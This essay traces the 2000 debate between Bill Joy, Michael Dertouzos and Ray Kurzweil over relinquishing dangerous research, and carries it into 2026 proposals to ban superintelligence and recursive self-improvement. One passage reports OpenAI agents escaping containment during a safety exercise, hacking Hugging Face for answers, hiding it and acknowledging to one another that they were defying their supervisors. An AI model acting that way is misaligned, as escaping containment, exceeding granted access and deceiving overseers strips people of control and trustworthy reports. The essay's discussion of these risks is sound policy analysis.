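# Whether the risk from self-replicating machines justifies halting AI research

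## The dispute between Bill Joy and Michael Dertouzos

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines might copy themselves out of control and destroy humanity. He argued that people should therefore give up some kinds of research. Michael Dertouzos, the director of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied that September in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000). He did not think research in computer science and artificial intelligence (AI) should stop because of a belief that intelligent machines will someday reproduce themselves and surpass us. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, then wrote in to disagree with both of them.

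### The people and the order of events

Joy was an unlikely person to raise the alarm. As a graduate student he had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He then helped found Sun and later worked on the Java programming language and three families of microprocessor. Markoff (2000) pointed out in the *New York Times* that earlier warnings about runaway technology had mostly come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

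Joy dated his unease to an evening in the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle after a conference session. Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle about whether people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction. He took it more seriously from Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind, and who gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In it Kurzweil predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with their machines, but Joy thought the book understated the danger.

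Joy gave an early version of the essay as a short speech at an American Academy of Arts and Sciences ceremony on October 2, 1999. The Academy later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). Joy described most of the dangers that the essay would make famous, but he asked only for a discussion of "what we want to become". He thought AI might exceed human intelligence "within the next century". In the longer version, published in *Wired*, he wrote that an intelligent robot was possible by 2030, and he also proposed giving up research.

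The April 2000 issue of *Wired* went on sale on March 13. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, was among the first to dismiss Joy's warning, telling Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology. In April the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec together at Stanford University for a conference called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", according to The Technium's article of the same name. Moravec argued that machines that wiped out humanity would still be a higher form of evolution, and one to be proud of. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) reports that the audience of about 1,000 responded well to Joy's call for limits, but his fellow scientists remained unconvinced.

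Dertouzos joined the dispute on September 1. Born in Athens, he had run his MIT laboratory since 1974 and was a forecaster himself. MIT CSAIL's *Michael Dertouzos*, an admiring memorial by a colleague, credits him with predicting in 1976 that three in four homes would have a desktop computer by the mid-1990s, and with describing in 1980 a worldwide network on which billions of people would buy, sell and exchange information. He also valued the fields that worried Joy. In MIT Technology Review's *MIT in Mourning*, the magazine's editor recalls asking him what a magazine about innovation should cover. Dertouzos answered "The Three Queens!", meaning information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). The editor adds that Dertouzos was moved most by the conviction that people had ended up serving their computers, when computers should serve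 people.

Kurzweil published his own answer to Joy in the trade weekly *Interactive Week* on October 23, 2000. He also wrote to *Technology Review* about Dertouzos's column, and the magazine printed his letter with a rejoinder in its January/February 2001 issue, under the title *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. The media theorist Geert Lovink forwarded the exchange to a mailing list that February. In *Technology, the double-edged sword* (2001), Lovink wondered why Americans felt so strongly about a technology that might be dangerous someday while so few of them minded companies and governments taking over the internet now.

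Dertouzos died in August 2001, at sixty-four. Joy left Sun in 2003 and told Reiss in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003) that he stood by everything he had written.

### What computers could do in 2000

Both sides had real evidence. Joy and Kurzweil could cite the rapid improvement in computer chips. Dixon (2000) reports in *Our Technological Future* that the first IBM PC, in 1981, ran at 4.77 megahertz (million clock ticks per second), and that new processors were reaching 1,000 megahertz by the autumn of 2000. This kind of progress is usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel. Strictly, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people in the dispute used the term for the growth of computing power in general.

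Small differences in the assumed doubling time compound into large differences in the forecast. Joy expected machines "a million times as powerful" as the personal computers of 2000 by 2030. A million is about twenty doublings, so he was assuming one every eighteen months for thirty years. Kurzweil took Moore's law to mean a quadrupling every two years, which gives a factor of about a billion over the same period. Dixon thought the record "nicely on target" for a doubling every two years, but his own figures fall a little short of that. They show clock speed rising from 4.77 to 1,000 megahertz in nineteen years, a factor of about 210, or one doubling every two and a half years. Thirty more years at that pace would give a factor of only about 4,000, though clock speed understates the gain because newer chips also do more per tick. Joy himself had believed until 1999 that the trend would run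 into physical limits around 2010. He changed his mind when a physicist told him that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. By 2003 he was telling Reiss that Moore's law might end around 2014.

Dertouzos's laboratory had built software that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, as long as the speaker stuck to a narrow subject such as the weather or booking a flight. Kurzweil had recently talked with someone who spoke only German, through a program that translated both sides aloud, though he admitted that it was "not perfect". These were about the best examples either man could offer, and Dertouzos denied that they amounted to intelligence, since the machines had no common sense to reason with. The trade press mostly agreed with him. Dixon wrote of "feeble progress in machine intelligence". The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*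 recommended Joy's essay but doubted that a robotic world would come in our lifetimes, citing "the relative failure of artificial intelligence". Even Joy said that when he designed software and microprocessors, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine.

In 2000, anyone could find Joy's view plausible from looking at computer hardware and Dertouzos's view plausible from using it.

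Most of them pictured the intelligent machine as a robot. In the argument today it is usually a *model*, a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's *weights*. Anyone who copies the weights and the software that runs them has copied the model, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier AI models because "they can act, with direct effects on their environment". In Joy's essay, *superintelligence* is something that Moravec imagines for robots. The word now means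 AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

### Three questions in one

Dertouzos's question contains three separate questions: whether machines will become intelligent, whether they would copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and whether research should stop now. The three men answered these separately.

A system is self-replicating if it makes a working copy of itself that can go on to make further copies. In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (Walker), published in a small literary magazine, Joy compared such a system to the flu. People in a factory have to build each bomb and someone has to set it off, whereas a flu virus takes over part of a person's body to make more of itself, and the new viruses do the same in the next person until the spread reaches some limit. The alarm comes from how quickly copies can multiply. If one machine makes one copy of itself a day,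 and every copy does the same, there will be more than a billion machines after thirty days, provided that nothing they need runs out.

Self-replication does not require intelligence. Dertouzos had written that chips need not get smarter just because they get faster, "let alone lead to self-replication", as though replication were harder to achieve than intelligence. Kurzweil replied that computer viruses were not very intelligent and had been replicating for years. Joy knew this from his work on networks. He held that copying inside a computer is a nuisance that at worst takes down a machine or a network, while copying in the physical world can do serious damage. But he too conflated intelligence with replication when he wrote, without giving an argument, that from the first intelligent robot it would be "only a small step to a robot species".

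Much of Joy's case does not depend on intelligent machines. When Salon interviewed him in April 2000, he talked mostly about disease. Celera Genomics had just announced that it had finished sequencing the human genome, and Joy feared that within twenty or thirty years "crazy people" would be able to design new diseases on their own computers and make them. This fear would stand even if Dertouzos was right that nobody had any idea how to build an intelligent machine. Dertouzos mentioned genetic engineering when he summed up Joy's argument, but spent his reply on intelligent machines.

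Someone can believe in the danger and still oppose halting the research. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines, and self-replicating ones built by nanotechnology in the 2020s or sooner, but he thought abandoning the research would be a mistake. When Kurzweil pressed Dertouzos on whether machine intelligence was possible, Dertouzos said "we don't know" and that there was no basis for asserting it either way.

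### What Joy proposed and what Dertouzos rejected

Joy called his proposal *relinquishment*. He explained in one sentence that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous, and should do so "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". When Dertouzos quoted that sentence in his column, he replaced the words about limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous with an ellipsis. Halfway through the column he asked whether to stop computer science and AI research, and a paragraph later he asked whether to "stop research altogether".

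Joy had not called for a halt to computer science research. He was still working in the field, trying to make software more reliable, and wrote that he would be morally obliged to quit if he came to believe that this work made the world less safe. As a precedent for relinquishment, he cited the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which ended a weapons programme without halting research in biology and led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. To enforce relinquishment, he wanted inspections modelled on those in weapons treaties and something like a Hippocratic oath for scientists and engineers. He later told Reiss that he did not want the government to do the enforcing, and that scientists would "have to police themselves".

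Still, it's hard to blame Dertouzos much, because Joy never said which kinds of knowledge he wanted to limit. When Salon asked what he would do, Joy answered that something had to be restricted, "their actions, the information itself, the tools to do it", but did not choose among them. He raised the idea of unpublished patents, then immediately added that it might make things worse. In 2003 he admitted to Reiss that he had left solutions out of the essay because they would have made it less striking, and that he was holding back a book of prescriptions because he was not satisfied with them. Joy also conceded in the essay that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". If so, a limit meant for the dangerous work will also restrict much of the harmless work.

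Other readers also took Joy to mean whole fields. Kurzweil (2000), who had discussed the matter with Joy in public and in private, described relinquishment in *Promise + Peril* as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research", giving nanotechnology as the example. He reported that they agreed that technology should progress and differed only on the "granularity" of what to give up. Joy seems to have wanted to prohibit something narrower than computer science but broader than a list of specific designs, without having decided exactly what.

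Dertouzos also accepted that research might have to stop, although the words "Absolutely not" appeared above his column. He ended the column by saying that people should stay vigilant and "ready to stop, when danger is imminent".

Joy held that some knowledge is too dangerous to pursue when its products can copy themselves, and that people must give it up before anyone has it. Dertouzos held that nobody can foresee where a technology will lead, so research should continue until the fear is based on more than imagination. Kurzweil held that the danger is real but thought abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground. He wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers renounce particular designs, such as machines that can replicate in a natural environment, while the rest of the field continues under regulation.

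## The case for stopping

Joy takes the long way round in his essay. He stops for *Star Trek*, his grandmother's distrust of antibiotics and a scene from a Woody Allen film, and he never sets out his reasoning in one place. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nuclear weapons took rare materials and closely guarded information to build, and chemical and biological weapons usually took a large programme. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics will take only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe.
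2. What these fields produce can replicate itself, so a single accident may be enough.
3. The danger builds up through small advances. Each looks sensible by itself, and companies make money from it, so there is no obvious place to stop.
4. Defensive shields would either fail or be about as dangerous as the things they guard against.
5. Nobody can take knowledge back once it is out, and the last breakthrough may come suddenly. People who wait for a clear sign of danger may wait too long.
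6. That leaves relinquishment, which Joy calls the "only realistic alternative".

Dertouzos was prepared to stop research once danger was imminent, so his real disagreement with Joy is over the fifth step. Joy thought the breakthrough to runaway replication might come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had a few years earlier. In that case, there would be too little time to act after the danger became clear.

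### How well the steps hold

The argument is strongest for disease. Viruses already replicate, so nobody has to invent that ability, and they need no rare ore. Joy's fear came from *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague that kills selectively.

Robots fit the argument badly because nobody can build one from knowledge alone. Building one takes motors, chips and a factory. Nanotechnology falls somewhere between robots and viruses. Physicists had once convinced Joy that it might not work at all, but he changed his mind after learning of single-molecule circuits, the same news that revived his faith in Moore's law. But a very small circuit can't build things, let alone copies of itself. Because Joy treats the three fields together, he can use evidence about viruses to reach a conclusion about robots.

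Joy's case against shields has the same problem. He discusses two, the first being the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that even local defences would let a few per cent of the missiles through. The second is the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the whole biosphere, made of tiny machines. Joy replies that it could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself, which is a good objection to that shield. He then says that "similar difficulties" apply to robotics and genetic engineering, without elaborating. But people defend against disease with vaccines, quarantine and early detection, none of which could attack the biosphere. These defences may well be too slow against an engineered plague, but Joy needed to argue that, because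 the rest of his case is strongest on disease.

Joy arrives at relinquishment by eliminating the alternatives he considers. The first is leaving Earth, but he asks who would be responsible for the people left behind and suggests that the danger could follow those who left. The second is building shields. He leaves out ordinary regulation and Kurzweil's proposal to give up particular designs. He also judges relinquishment more leniently than the other options. He rejects shields as unachievable or undesirable, but says that checking whether the world has given up a technology is a difficult problem but "not an unsolvable" one.

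### The small step from a robot to a species

Joy claimed, without arguing for it, that it is a "small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. In his account, that step turns a clever machine into a threat to everyone.

Even an intelligent person cannot build a computer alone, because it takes mines, refineries, chip plants and thousands of specialists. The first intelligent robot would be in the same position. Joy's only evidence that replication might be easy comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had written about a peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids, that speeds up its own synthesis. This has no bearing on how hard it is to make a robot, though it may tell us something about the origin of life.

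A passage from Moravec that Joy quotes suggests a way to fill the gap. If robots could do every job that people do, enough of them could run the mines and chip plants needed to make more robots, and they would multiply in the way an economy grows. Moravec imagines robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford to live. He compares people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years of the northern mammals' arrival. The scenario is coherent, but it requires a whole economy, it would take years, and everyone would see it happening. Moravec also thought that governments could tax the robots and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". The step may be possible, but it is a large one and quite unlike a laboratory accident.

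The step from an intelligent machine to a self-replicating one is small for software, since anyone with a model's weights can copy it. Joy dismissed self-replicating software as a nuisance and saw the danger of intelligent machines in robots, which are the hardest to copy.

After decades of trying to make software reliable, Joy also concluded that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities", and took this as a reason to fear what engineers would build. It is equally a reason to doubt that they would build it by 2030. Both the fear and the doubt could be justified if people learn to make powerful machines before they learn to make dependable ones, and I suspect this version of Joy's worry has held up best.

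The essay also describes a route to disaster that doesn't require replication. Joy quotes a passage he found in Kurzweil's book, and he learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. In the passage, people hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines make them better. Eventually the systems are too complex for people to run, and switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. When he raised such scenarios with his friend Danny Hillis, who had designed supercomputers, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy doesn't reply directly, although his third step warns about this kind of gradual change. By the time he proposes relinquishment, he is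 discussing replication again and no longer mentions dependence on machines.

### What Joy took from the atomic scientists

Joy cites the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that researchers will not stop by themselves. Its scientists, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that fear, and some of the physicists felt that perhaps the work should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing. He said that the United Nations, soon to be founded, should know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy finds this reason "a bit strange" and thinks the work more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was nearly ready.

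The physicists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite an early calculation by Edward Teller that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Within a month of the test, the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Joy quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the bombs were dropped because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

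The United States attempted relinquishment in 1946, when it put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan grew out of a proposal Oppenheimer had helped write, which called for countries to hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concludes that an arms race is very hard to end, so people must give up a dangerous technology before one starts.

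This history supports Joy's diagnosis better than his remedy of relinquishment. He says 1945 was the simpler case, because people could more or less separate military from commercial nuclear work and radioactivity made tests easy to detect, yet relinquishment still failed. He sees an advantage in 2000 because the work is driven by habit, desire, the economic system and a "competitive need to know", rather than by war or an implacable enemy. But those forces may be harder to stop than a war, since wars eventually end.

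### The odds

Joy cites two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Leslie's figure is a hundred thousand times the three in a million that the physicists accepted in 1945. But the physicists calculated theirs, and Teller later said that he could rule out the danger entirely. Leslie and Kurzweil were making judgements about the whole human future. Joy gives no time period for either figure and does not divide the risk among the technologies. In a footnote he mentions that Leslie's estimate rises under Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument", which is that people should hesitate to believe they are among the very first humans who will ever live. Everyone alive now would be exceptionally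 early if many more generations followed. Leslie points out that this argument can only revise existing estimates, not produce one.

Neither figure shows how much stopping would lower the risk, which is what someone deciding whether to stop needs to know. The reduction would not have to be large. With six billion people alive in 2000, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save sixty million lives on average, without counting anyone born later. Joy could therefore discount most of Leslie's 30 per cent and still have a case, but that case depends on the assumption that stopping makes things safer. Kurzweil accepted odds not much better than even and still opposed relinquishment, because he expected it to drive the work underground.

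### Inspectors, an oath and the cost

Joy knew that enforcement would be hard. The harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, he wrote, the harder it is to check compliance, and in commercial biotechnology the two can look much the same. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and new kinds of protection for intellectual property so that companies would accept it. He expected strong resistance over privacy. He also wanted scientists to swear to refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it, "even at high personal cost". He thought this oath would answer a call by Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

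The easier it is to cause a catastrophe, the more reason Joy has to want relinquishment, but the less he can expect it to work. If one person with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe, as the first step of his argument holds, an oath kept by ninety-nine scientists in a hundred does not prevent it, and inspectors have to find every small group with a computer.

Joy admits that genetic engineering may soon provide treatments for most diseases, which people would lose if the research stopped. He replies that material progress does not make people happy, citing the Dalai Lama, and that near immortality is not the only utopia worth having. This is a reasonable response to the hope of living forever, but a poor one to people who are ill and need those treatments.

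### The case for prohibition in 2026

Today's campaigners have a narrower target, the development of superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for prohibiting it until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, included the demand in the findings of a draft Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), along with warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI.

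Unlike Joy's relinquishment, this prohibition has conditions for ending it. It also reverses Dertouzos's rule, under which research continues until someone shows that danger is near. Under the Statement, development waits until scientists agree that it is safe. The Statement names nobody to decide when scientists or the public agree, so the wait could be very long.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". This is Joy's fifth step, except that Miotti thinks the warnings have started.

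Sanders cited a possible example when he announced a ban that September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they had done and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Joy had no comparable example in 2000. The incident is evidence about control rather than replication, since the agents broke out to complete an ordinary assignment and needed no drive to survive or multiply.

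Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that bills in the United States and Britain sought a ban.

### What the American bill would forbid

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, but it has not become law. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), describes a permanent ban only on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before releasing anything to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

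How much that halt covers depends on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much easier to meet than the usual one, which requires AI to outperform the best humans at virtually everything, so the bill would ban even a system that only equalled people.

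The bill also restricts what it calls precursor characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, reports that there are six and that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Self-replication, the trait that alarmed Joy most, is not among these five, so the bill covers it, if at all, only as the remaining item on the list.

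Reason's main objection is hard to answer. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the leading labs' current models already have two forbidden traits, and possessing those models would be a crime. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which is compatible with this reading because simpler systems would still be legal. Sanders defended the bill by saying that companies that admit to losing control should not make their products "even more advanced". That is a reason to stop building stronger models, but it does not by itself justify outlawing the ones that people are using.

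Casar has since discussed a narrower bill that would address only recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November he posted "Ban RSI" and told an interviewer that this "skinny bill" would be a priority in the next Congress. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term once and never defines it.

Self-replication does appear by name in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Joy had complained that there was no profit in publicising the dangers, yet senior people at AI companies were now doing so. The signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never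 do or be used to do. One example given is a prohibition on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The organisers offer this only as an illustration and endorse no particular red line, so the signatories have not all asked for a ban on self-replication. The prohibition would also allow a company to let its models improve themselves if a person authorised it.

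### From copying to self-improvement

That exception matters because recursive self-improvement would probably begin with a company's permission. The company would use its AI to build better AI, which would then help to build the next, and the company may want every step to happen. Joy, by contrast, imagined machines that multiplied after escaping.

Copying still plays a part in the risk. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. A company that automated their work could run many copies of its model in parallel, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. These copies would be dangerous because of what they help to invent, even if they never left the company's own computers.

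Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on how quickly each generation produces the next. If the first generation takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, all later generations arrive within two years of the start. If each one takes ten per cent longer than the last because the easy discoveries are gone, progress slows. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, says that the pace is uncertain and that there are reasons to expect either outcome.

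AI has at least begun to speed up its own development. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. If that quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. But AI also helps with the work that people still lead. Reason reports that the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help.

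This is far more evidence than Joy had for his robots, but it does not settle what a ban should forbid. The AI Security Institute notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that the term recursive self-improvement often means full automation, with no human intervention. A law that used that definition would allow today's practice, while a law against AI that greatly accelerates research would probably prohibit it. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute seems to want something closer to the broader law. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he calls on countries to make companies immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been ...".

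Brakel also wants governments to invest in ways to verify what AI hardware is doing, so that the United States and China could one day check each other's compliance with a deal. Joy could not have proposed this for his three technologies, because he thought they would not need large facilities. The most advanced AI does need them, which is why the U.S. Senate draft on data centres tries to slow AI by stopping construction. But controlling facilities helps only until a company has finished training a model. After that, the model's weights are a file, and anyone who obtains it has the kind of knowledge that Joy said nobody could contain again once it was released.

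## The case for waiting until there is evidence

Dertouzos argued that nobody in 2000 knew enough about self-replicating machines to justify giving up research, though he did not argue that the machines would be harmless. He devoted much of his column in MIT Technology Review to attacking the assumption that people can work out in advance where a technology will lead. Joy's case depends on this assumption, which Dertouzos called arrogant.

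### Inventors who guessed wrong

Dertouzos thought that for thousands of innovations "the early assessment is unrelated to the outcome". His first examples come from his own field. In 1963 he and his colleagues built time-shared computers so that many users could split the cost of a $2 million processor. In 1970 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pioneered the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, so that it could tell its contractors to share expensive computers instead of buying computers for them. Both projects succeeded because they let people share information, which was not why anyone had built them. The engineers who later linked the networks into the internet did not expect the web. Radar was first used in war and became essential to air travel, and research on nuclear weapons led to nuclear medicine.

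His examples do not fully support that conclusion. The Arpanet did let contractors share machines, and nuclear weapons research did produce nuclear weapons, even though both also had surprising uses. Engineers may therefore be good at predicting a machine's capabilities even if they are bad at predicting its uses, and Joy was mostly predicting capabilities. Kurzweil called the argument irrelevant for a similar reason. He wrote in his exchange with Dertouzos that nobody has to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen.

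Dertouzos then claimed that people cannot tell whether cars, nuclear power and nuclear medicine have been good for society on balance, even more than fifty years after inventing them. Yet Joy wanted people to judge technologies that did not exist. If Dertouzos was right, this is a good objection to adding up all the future harms and benefits of a technology. But Joy asked the narrower question of whether certain machines could wipe people out. Someone can answer that without knowing whether the machines would be good on balance, just as everyone knows that cars kill people without having settled whether cars were a good idea.

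### What is imagined and what is likely

The column's best argument is about evidence. Dertouzos wanted a clear line between what people imagine and what is likely, and said that blurring it was "tantamount to quackery". He acknowledged that chips were getting faster, but argued that speed doesn't make a machine intelligent, just as moving your arms faster doesn't make you brighter. He also saw no technologies "on the research horizon" that might lead to intelligent machines. Research can't stop for every catastrophe people can imagine, so it is reasonable to ask for some sign that a particular one might happen.

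He also asked for respect for the "natural human urge to probe our universe", though he did not think that something is right just because it is natural. He argued that people are part of nature and that nature reacts to grand plans in unpredictable ways, so anyone who proposes to restrict human curiosity should be as cautious as someone who proposes to regulate the ozone layer.

### Constant people and changing tools

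In an exchange with Dertouzos, Kurzweil wrote that technology grows exponentially. Dertouzos agreed that chips did, but replied that exponential change did not extend to the people who use them. He said that word processors running on millions of transistors had not helped anyone write better than Socrates, Descartes or Lao Tzu, and that people still needed food, shelter and love, as they had for thousands of years. In his view, technology empowers people only when it fits their ability to use it, which he thought happened less often than people would like. He pointed out that millions of people in Africa had AIDS despite the progress in computing.

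This is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's promises, but it does much less to answer Joy's fears. A new medicine helps only if clinics can deliver it and patients take it, whereas an engineered disease doesn't need the cooperation of the people it infects.

Dertouzos answered worries about misuse by comparing technology to an axe, which can build a house or chop off a head. He wrote that the ratio of good to evil uses is the same as the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant through the ages. But Joy was worried about how much damage each evil person could do, and that can grow even if the ratio stays constant. Suppose one person in a million would kill strangers at random if they could. That was about six thousand people in 2000. If all of them had axes, they might have killed tens of thousands of people, but a single one who could make a plague might kill millions.

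Dertouzos also explained that he made his own forecasts by taking the wildest ideas he could find and keeping those that people would find useful. He had learned to do this from watching some fifty start-ups come out of his laboratory. The method is sensible for finding products but bad for finding disasters, because it discards ideas that nobody would want.

He remained agnostic about machine intelligence and found the uncertainty exciting, because it was a reason "to go find out".

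### Ready to stop

Dertouzos closes by saying that people should be "ready to stop," which changes the meaning of everything before it. The remark is easy to miss, and the Foresight Institute's short page of excerpts, *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, omits it.

The remark amounts to a *trigger rule*, a commitment to continue research until a stated sign of danger appears and then stop. In his reply to Kurzweil, Dertouzos also accepted ethical guidelines, regulatory oversight, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, though he considered these only partial remedies.

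Dertouzos gives two very different thresholds for when to stop. Halfway through the column he says that people should wait to find out whether there is more to the dangers than imagination, but at the end he says that they should stop when danger is imminent. Years could pass between the two. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was real, but nobody could infer from it that humanity was about to lose control. Dertouzos doesn't say what to do in between, which is what much of the argument in 2026 is about.

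Dertouzos's rule is also hard to reconcile with his opening argument that early assessments have nothing to do with outcomes. Recognising imminent danger requires a forecast. If the argument were right, nobody could follow the rule, and Dertouzos could not have called Kurzweil's machines unlikely. He must have believed that people can foresee some things, presumably those that are close and for which they have evidence. That position is reasonable, but much more modest than the one he took in attacking Joy.

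The stronger claim, that nobody can see where research is going, counts against reassurance as much as against alarm, because it means nobody can predict that the results will be harmless. The surprises on Dertouzos's list are nearly all pleasant, but there are harmful ones too. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as a safe coolant for refrigerators, and scientists took decades to realise that these chemicals damaged the ozone layer. Nobody can predict the consequences of stopping research either. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't favour either course, and Dertouzos needed another reason to treat continuing as the default.

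He thought reason had failed too often, so people should also use their emotions and beliefs, and have faith "in ourselves, our fellow human beings and our universe". In the column, faith is both the reason to continue research by default and part of how people decide when to stop, since they are supposed to use their "full humanity" to judge whether danger is imminent.

Dertouzos's appeal to our full humanity, feelings as well as reason, is a weak guide to whether research should stop. Joy's feelings led him to favor stopping, and dread is as much a part of full humanity as hope is. The appeal is partly right, because people can use reason to estimate a risk but can't decide by reason alone how much risk to accept for a cure or a discovery. But feelings about a danger don't reveal how close it is. Dertouzos once boasted to an airline employee that he had stopped flying with the company because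 of its poor safety record. The employee replied that if he was fated to die by aircraft, the plane would find him in his bed. Dertouzos took this as a reminder of forces outside reason, but taken literally it is also a reason not to bother with vigilance.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed Dertouzos's position much further, beginning with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and then people have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign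 their buildings around it before they gained much. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement but needed more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads hurt people.

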